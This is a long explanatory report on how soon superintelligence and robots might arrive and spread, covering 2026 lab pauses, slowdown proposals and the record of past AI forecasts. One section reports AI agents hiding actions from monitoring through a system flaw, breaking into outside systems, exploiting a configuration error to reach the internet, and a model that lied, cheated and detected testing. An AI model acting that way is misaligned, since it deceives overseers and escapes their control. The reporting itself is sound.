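These delays partly overlap, because a company can order machines while it builds the factory. Suppose a superintelligence appears at the end of 2027, and designing the robots and equipping the first factories takes all of 2028. If output then rises steadily from nothing in January 2029 to a million a month in December, factories would build about six million robots by the end of the year. That is three times as many as tripling would give, but fewer than two for every 1,000 workers worldwide.

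A company could save time by building factories before its robots can do general work, as Tesla is doing. But a later change to the hand, which contains some of the robot's smallest and most intricate parts, could make some of the new factory equipment useless. Waiting for a finished design would avoid that waste, but a company that waited until the middle of 2029 would have little chance of building a million robots before 2030.

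## Would such systems be put to use as soon as they existed?

A company that built a superintelligence would probably start using it within weeks. Most other organisations would take much longer, and for a while they might not know it existed.

### Who would get it first

Deployment, meaning regular use for real work, takes three forms. In internal use, the developer's staff and AI agents work with the model. In a limited release, the developer gives chosen customers access, often with conditions. In a general release, anyone with an account can use it.

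Internal use can start almost at once because the developer already has the chips, the engineers and plenty of suitable work. METR found that Anthropic's staff were using models that were unavailable outside the company. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on 30 November 2026 the company announced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model in research on more capable successors. Since the company regards this wait as a slowdown, it presumably used to start sooner.

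The public can get access to a model months after its developer does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. At the doubled pace that METR estimated, four months brings as much progress as eight months used to. If a fast feedback loop began during such a gap, the company's internal models could become far better than anything on sale.

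A superintelligence would be hard to keep secret for long because many employees would know about it. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. But METR's heavily redacted study shows that outsiders can learn a great deal and still be unable to publish it.

Even the developer may miss some of what its models do. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this.

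Developers often limit the release of a model that has dangerous abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. The company gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities, and planned to widen access later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A superintelligence would have many dangerous abilities, so its developer would have good reasons to delay a general release.

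Commercial pressure, however, favours early release. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI released Astra even though its testers had said they could not determine whether it was safe. Rodriguez adds that, about half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November and was available that day to developers and several groups of paying subscribers, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

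### The pauses and delays of 2026

Both companies held back some training and some releases during the year.

| Action | Began or announced | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back Mythos | February | About four months |
| OpenAI held up its largest planned training run | August | A few weeks, until 28 August |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | August | Several weeks |
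| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Late September | Under two weeks, until 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic postponed training its next model | November | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |
| Anthropic stopped general release of new advanced models | November | Still in force in early December |

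The August pauses followed the discovery that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. When training resumed, the models had no internet access.

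OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. It released an improved Astra in mid-November, two to seven weeks later than planned (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

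Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to make its models harder to steal, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has already fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, and it kept releasing other models that autumn. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

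Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the hold on general release separately from the training delay, and the two have different effects. A hold on release keeps a finished model from the public, but the company can still use it to build the next one.

### Who wants to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of AI companies, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

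Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His November essay proposes a law under which a significantly more capable model could not be used to help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Officials could extend the wait and could also block internal use of a model they considered too dangerous.

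Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Developers would raise the limit as their safety methods improved. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Trump and Jensen Huang oppose a slowdown, The Indian Express reports. Trump said in late September that the United States would not slow down. David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning a leading company would shape the rules to protect itself from competitors (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)). The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight,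 while this argument is happening in public.

The administration prefers its voluntary accord. On 3 December the companies that signed it set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The internal teams and outside auditors are due by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors may find problems that lead a company to delay a model, but none of these commitments limits how quickly a company can deploy one.

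### What would push the dates past 2029?

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several measures would delay its milestones, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
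| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for top-expert-dominating AI |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months for the researcher, 3.5–5 months for top-expert-dominating AI |
| A 15% cap on the share of computing power used for research into better AI, from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may matter that much to the competition between them, but it barely changes the forecast, because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods while the big training run is on hold. Lifland suspects that the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

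A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every round of the feedback loop. Reaching top-expert-dominating AI takes more rounds than reaching a superhuman researcher, so more delays add up. The estimates are the middle values of wide ranges, and the estimate for the 60–90-day wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

A system due at the end of 2027 would have to be more than two years late to miss the late 2020s, and one due at the end of 2028 more than a year late. The measures Anthropic has adopted add up to about a month of delay. The 15% cap could just about delay a system due in late 2028 until 2030, but delaying one due in 2027 that long would take a stricter measure.

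One stricter option is a freeze, which bans companies from using models above a chosen level of ability for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider combining a computing cap with a waiting period or a freeze. A freeze has no built-in end, so it could postpone superintelligence for as long as governments enforced it. OpenAI's proposed limit could have the same effect if safety methods improved slowly.

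A two-year slowdown in the United States alone might not be enough. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. On the simplest reading, if an American company would otherwise have built a superintelligence at the end of 2027, a Chinese company without that help could build one in early 2029. A chip shortage might delay it further. ChinaTalk argues that moderate American restrictions would not necessarily end the country's lead, but Lifland thinks the long slowdown he wants probably requires an agreement with China.

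### The case that use will spread over decades

Even without a slowdown, most of the economy might take a long time to use a superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, the decision to use those products, and the slower changes that organisations have to make to benefit from them. A laboratory can speed up progress in methods without doing much to speed up the other stages.

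One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. They argue that hospitals are right to adopt such tools slowly, because mistakes can do serious harm and often appear only in real use. They expect AI to change the economy over decades. They also doubt that AI will far outperform trained people at some important tasks, such as forecasting political events, so they reject part of the superintelligence forecast itself.

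Their main historical comparison is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David described its slow spread in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

The delay came mostly from the need to redesign factories, not from the quality of the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then put up single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory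 to do this, so many waited until the old one wore out.

### How fast is AI spreading?

People have taken up AI far faster than factories took up motors. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population, by October 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026. Trying a chatbot takes a minute and doesn't require rebuilding anything, so Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of adoption to be quick.

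Companies are slower to adopt AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by six percentage points a year, half of firms will use AI by about spring 2031. If it instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate, half will use it by spring 2029. Either date is less than nine years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas electric motors took nearly 40 years to supply half of factory power. This comparison overstates how quickly AI is spreading, though, because a firm may count as a user when one employee drafts emails with it.

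In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. Something similar happened with early electric motors, which many factories had before they benefited much from them. The lack of change could also mean the agents are not yet reliable enough, in which case better models would help quickly.

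### Could a superintelligence clear its own path?

Unlike an electric motor, a superintelligence could help redesign the workplace around it by writing the software that connects it to a company's old databases, reorganising the work and training the staff. It might also need less reorganisation, because an employer could treat it like a new remote worker if it could join video calls, read the same documents as everyone else and learn a job in an afternoon.

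Even if established companies hesitated, new firms could build their whole business around AI and take customers from them, much as a new single-storey factory could undercut an old one. In software, advertising or customer support, this could happen in months.

Other obstacles don't depend on how clever the system is. A trial that measures whether cancer patients survive for five years takes five years, unless regulators accept earlier signs of success. A court may require a human lawyer, and a hospital may refuse a system whose errors nobody will insure. A superintelligence could argue for changing these rules, but the more persuasive it was, the more reason people would have to be careful about its advice.

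The slow-diffusion argument is weakest for internal use at AI companies. An AI developer understands the product, can check much of its work automatically and doesn't need to persuade a customer. A superhuman researcher could therefore speed up AI research almost immediately, while most firms were still deciding how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument casts little doubt on whether a superintelligence could exist in 2028, but it gives good reasons to doubt that one would be running most hospitals, banks and government offices by 2029.

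### Robots near people

Robots face further delays because they can injure people. Under the main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, employers can keep people away from a robot with fences or sensors, or limit its speed and force so that a collision does no serious harm. Stopping the robot is the usual response to danger, but a two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut.

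The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 10218, has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance. A new standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Manufacturers can sell these robots before the standard is published, but they have to demonstrate safety in some other way, and cautious customers may wait.

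In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. If a robot relies on a self-learning system to keep people safe, an outside body must assess it before sale. A manufacturer can avoid this by using a conventional safety system, such as a scanner that stops the robot when someone comes close. This is practical in a warehouse but not for a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed.

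Software updates raise a similar problem. Under the regulation, a change can require a new safety assessment if the manufacturer had not planned for it and it creates a new hazard. The United States has no general approval process for workplace robots, but employers must protect workers from serious known hazards.

Manufacturers also have to consider who pays when a robot hurts somebody. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the person to prove one. Insurers will probably charge a lot to cover household robots until they have several years of accident records.

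Until robots are more reliable, people will also have to supervise them. If each robot needed help for two minutes in every hour, one person could look after at most 30, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. A million robots working at once would need at least 33,000 supervisors on duty. A superintelligence in a data centre might do this job better than people, but regulators and insurers would first have to accept one AI as a safeguard on another.

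## How did confident AI timelines from the 1950s to the 2010s turn out?

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and so far it has not arrived by any of the predicted dates that have passed. Several narrower predictions came true decades late, and some of the best-known later ones cannot be judged yet. The table shows where the predictions stood in early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Result |
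|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | In five-minute conversations, people would take a computer for a person at least 30% of the time | About 2000 | True 14 to 25 years late, depending on the test |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer would be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | True at least 29 years late |
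| Simon, 1960 | Machines could do any work a person can do | 1980 | False |
| Irving John Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine would probably exist | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Researchers would largely solve AI "within a generation" | 1990s | False |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981 | Intelligent computers | Early 1990s | False |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence would be common | 2038 | Open |
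| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, no earlier than 2005 | 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer would pass the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, about 2001 | AI beyond human level, probably in 2008 or 2010 | 2020 | False |

### The founders of the field

Simon and Newell (1958), two of the founders of AI research, made four ten-year predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the text of a November 1957 speech. Besides the chess champion and the theorem, they expected computers to write music that critics would value. They also expected most theories in psychology to become computer programs or statements about them.

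Simon and Newell were confident because they had a new method. They programmed a computer to use heuristics, the rules of thumb that help people find a solution without checking every possibility. Until then, computers had mostly solved problems that people could state exactly and work through by a known procedure, which left out most of an executive's decisions. Their program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a famous work of logic by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, and one of its proofs was more elegant than the book's.

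Simon and Newell warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that the speech nevertheless drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians.

IBM's Deep Blue beat chess champion Garry Kasparov 40 years after the speech. It won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second rather than by thinking like a grandmaster. It is harder to say when the prediction about a theorem came true. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 60 years, but people, not the program, had posed the problem. The mathematical results of October 2026 that impressed Christiano probably fit the word "discover" better. Critics can still argue about computer music, and most psychologists never turned their theories into programs.

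Simon's boldest claim was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced the claim to 1960, though writers often cite it from a 1965 book. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services.

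This context helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests, because his claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, even when one side is better at all of them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still operate and leave the typing to him. Simon could therefore have believed both that machines would be able to do every job by 1980 and that people would still have work.

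Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he estimated that the explosion in scientific progress would come in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would exist by the end of the century. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 date.

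Good reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a small lizard but only about a million to turn an early human into a modern one, so he thought matching the lizard was the main problem. He thought a machine with a baby's abilities would cost many times more to build, but one with a young Newton's abilities would cost only slightly more than the baby. This argument ranks the problems by difficulty but doesn't estimate how many years each would take, and Good offered 1978 only as a guess.

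In 1961 Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime (he died in 2016). By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines.

The most extreme quotation from the period may be invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years, and would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy in 2016. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot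 Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's 1967 statement is better evidence of overconfidence because he published it himself.

Japan's government funded the Fifth Generation project under a ten-year plan. Its engineers built computers with many processors that drew logical conclusions in parallel. They hoped that enough fast deduction from stored facts would let a machine converse, translate and give expert advice. The United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. When the main project ended in 1992, the parallel computers worked, but none could hold an ordinary conversation, and cheaper general-purpose machines were overtaking them.

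### Forecasts from computing power

From the 1970s, some forecasters based their timelines on a trend instead of intuition. The computing power a dollar could buy had been growing exponentially for decades. These forecasters estimated how much computing the brain does, then extended the trend to predict when a computer would match it.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030. The hardware came early. By 2017, a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could do about that many operations a second. But this did not make computers as intelligent as people, because nobody had written the necessary software.

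Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, based the forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* "largely" on the same trend. He believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within 30 years, by 2023, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also allowed for routes other than AI, such as using biology to make people cleverer. Vinge (2010) stood by the same window in his notes for a talk. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, his forecast will have been correct, but a 25-year window is much easier to get right than a single year.

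Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy convinced just over 30% of judges that it was human, narrowly passing the mark associated with Turing. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a human, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has bet $10,000 that a computer will pass a harder version, in which three judges each interview it for two hours.

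Passing either version would not require superintelligence. In the 2000s, even Kurzweil, the best-known optimist of his generation, put the singularity, when machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence, at 2045. Some forecasters now expect superintelligence by 2028.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, though he is now known for warning that it would probably kill everyone. The institute's best guess was that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020. Yudkowsky has since disowned much of what he wrote at the time.

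### What the forecasters got wrong

Early researchers often took success on a narrow problem as a sign of general ability, which *Fortune* magazine called the "first-step fallacy" in 1982. Some believed that anyone who understood great chess would have understood the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could beat Kasparov and do nothing else. Simple programs failed on larger problems partly because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. With ten options at every step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 100 billion billion possible 20-step plans.

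Many researchers also underrated the difficulty of perception and movement. Simon and Newell cited a program that could tell an O from an A as evidence of progress. In 1966 MIT researchers asked students to build much of a visual system in one summer, but computers took nearly 50 more years to recognise objects in photographs about as well as people. Simon did, however, put handling things in rough surroundings first on his list of jobs that people would keep, and Good recognised that matching a lizard's abilities would be the hard part.

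Good wrongly assumed that few problems would remain once machines matched a lizard. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible but unlikely that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser points out that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. When the computer scientist Danny Hillis first visited Minsky's laboratory in 1974, the field seemed to be growing explosively. A few years later, researchers found that methods from the early demonstrations did not work on larger problems. By 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, thought AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years.

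The forecasts based on computing power similarly assumed that AI needed no further insight, and many forecasters never argued for this assumption. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of work and money, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. Faster chips came from grind, but a trend in chip speed can predict when AI will arrive only if no further insight is needed.

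### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also studied predictions in bulk, using 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had found in the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If someone had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, so the 95 predictions are not all about the same event.

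About a third of the predictions were that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. One common explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant but comes too late to embarrass them during their career. Another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, found little support. Of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan Armstrong and Sotala could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

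The study became known for finding that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. But *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, but it was read as recording whether the person was an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

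| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People working specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, though both groups were small. The AGI researchers may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to choose that work.

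AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how Grace's project then cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, and added missing ones, which left 65 predictions. The median year by which forecasters thought AI more likely than not was 2037. For AI researchers outside AGI who had made predictions since 2000, it was 2051. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, the typical forecast here will have been too late.

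Only the oldest predictions stood out as unusually optimistic. All six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. If those forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been 1.6%. AI Impacts also found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, presumably because people with exciting forecasts are keener to publish them. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that asking groups who are already optimistic about AI can make the median predicted date around two decades earlier.

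Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the 15 predictions already proved wrong looked much like the rest, and suspected that newer forecasts shared their flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why the resemblance does not imply this. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed, and half of the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. Short predictions fail first, so failed predictions should look shorter than the rest. If they look the same, later forecasters must have chosen different time spans from earlier ones.

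The collection is also a small and uneven sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including survey answers. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned collection came from three groups: early AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### A less overconfident field than its reputation

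Muehlhauser concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now exaggerate even that period's excitement. In a 1972 survey of more than 60 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human level within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005.

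Some prominent people doubted the early dates at the time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". When Minsky offered to bet on what the IBM 704 could eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique in 1965, which Muehlhauser judges largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists himself after talking to them for a few hours, but probably not after a week of serious study.

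The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems rather than human-level AI. Companies were buying these programs, which applied specialists' rules to one kind of problem, and one saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn that expectations had risen too far. The search behind the collection found only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power.

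### What past failure says about 2027 to 2029

Sceptics argue that experts have been wrong about AI for 70 years, so the current dates are probably wrong too. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) draws the milder lesson that experts may be too excited by a field's advances to see how much work remains.

The number of failed predictions proves little, because until an invention arrives, every prediction of it that has come due is wrong, whether the invention is two years away or 200, as was true of aeroplanes in 1902. The history does show that excitement among leading researchers is weak evidence by itself. Suppose someone would otherwise give human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and assumes that researchers are always excited in the decade before it arrives. Researchers were also excited in about two of the seven decades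 from the 1950s to the 2010s, none of which produced human-level AI. On those figures, learning that researchers are excited again should raise the estimate to about 16%. A much higher estimate would need other evidence.

Today's forecasters reply that they have better evidence. Nobody in 1962 could measure how a machine's general ability changed from year to year, but METR's time horizons and Epoch's index try to do this. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives some historical support for preferring such methods. It examined five famous cases and concluded that models do better than expert judgement.

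However, Moravec and Vinge also relied on a measured trend, the growth in computer speed, and it continued. Their forecasts were weakest in assuming that faster computers would lead to intelligence. Forecasts based on METR's tasks require a smaller leap, but they still assume that progress on tidy, checkable work will lead to superintelligence.

Some of the old mistakes apply less today. A single model can now write programs, prove theorems and draft contracts, so its success is much less narrow than Deep Blue's. Weakness at physical movement matters for robots but hardly at all for a system that works through a computer. It is still very hard to tell how many problems remain. METR found no serious obstacle to another year of fast progress, but a visitor to MIT in 1974 might have reached the same conclusion about AI then.

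Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs for the board game Go, guessed that computers might need another ten years to beat top players, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016. As recently as 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2070. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits he once thought his acquaintances were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. One of them, Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. But they were betting that AI would matter enormously, which is easier to predict than the year it will reach a particular milestone.

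The forecasts of 2026 also have closer dates than earlier ones, which were typically set about 20 years ahead. In September, Musk forecast that AI would surpass humans in every field by the end of 2027, only about 15 months later. Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected, and Turing's prediction took at most one and a half times as long as he expected. If Musk's forecast slipped in the same proportions, it would come true between the summer of 2028 and the autumn of 2031. This range is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out predictions that have not yet come true, such as Good's and Minsky's, whose delays cannot yet be calculated.

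## How have promises about robots and self-driving cars turned out?

Most promises that set a date for self-driving cars or humanoid robots have come true years late or not at all. Cars are the closest precedent for AI entering the physical world, because a robotaxi, like a household robot, has to cope with changing surroundings, act in real time and avoid hurting people. Companies also began setting dates for cars about ten years earlier than for humanoids, so many of the dates for cars have passed.

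### Ten promises about cars

In the table, a driverless car has nobody on board who is responsible for driving, although staff elsewhere may help it.

| Promise | Due | What existed then | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012: ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | Trial rides near Phoenix with a safety driver | Driverless rides from October 2020, three years late |
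| Nissan, August 2013: several affordable self-driving models | 2020 | Driver assistance | Not met |
| Musk, December 2015: "complete autonomy" | End of 2017 | Driver assistance | Not met in cars that people own |
| Ford, August 2016: mass-produced robotaxis with no steering wheel | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers | Ford gave up in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016: most of its rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | A few trial cars with safety drivers | Not met |
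| Musk, October 2016: Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | End of 2017 | No such drive | A similar drive, eight years late |
| General Motors, November 2017: robotaxis at scale in big cities | 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers | Small driverless service from February 2022, two years late, since closed |
| Waymo, early 2018: driverless taxis open to the public | End of 2018 | Taxis with safety drivers | October 2020, nearly two years late |
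| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Several hundred cars | About 71,000 paid trips a day |
| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | None | About 800 authorised in Texas |

The first driverless services arrived two to three years late, and the promises of huge fleets are still unmet four to six years after their deadlines.

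Musk's promise of a coast-to-coast self-driving trip has been only loosely met. At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner named David Moss reported crossing from Los Angeles to South Carolina without touching the controls. He still had to sit behind the wheel and plug the car in, though Musk had promised the car would charge itself.

Short deadlines were no more reliable than long ones. Google expected to take five years and took eight, or 1.6 times as long. Musk allowed 14 months for the coast-to-coast drive, and even a looser version of it took about eight times that.

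Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will soon be dexterous, judges the companies more harshly. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled, even late. This is presumably partly because he doesn't accept a car as self-driving if it relies on remote staff, though most passengers would probably be satisfied with a car that arrives with nobody in it.

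### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, is well ahead of its competitors. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and it now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

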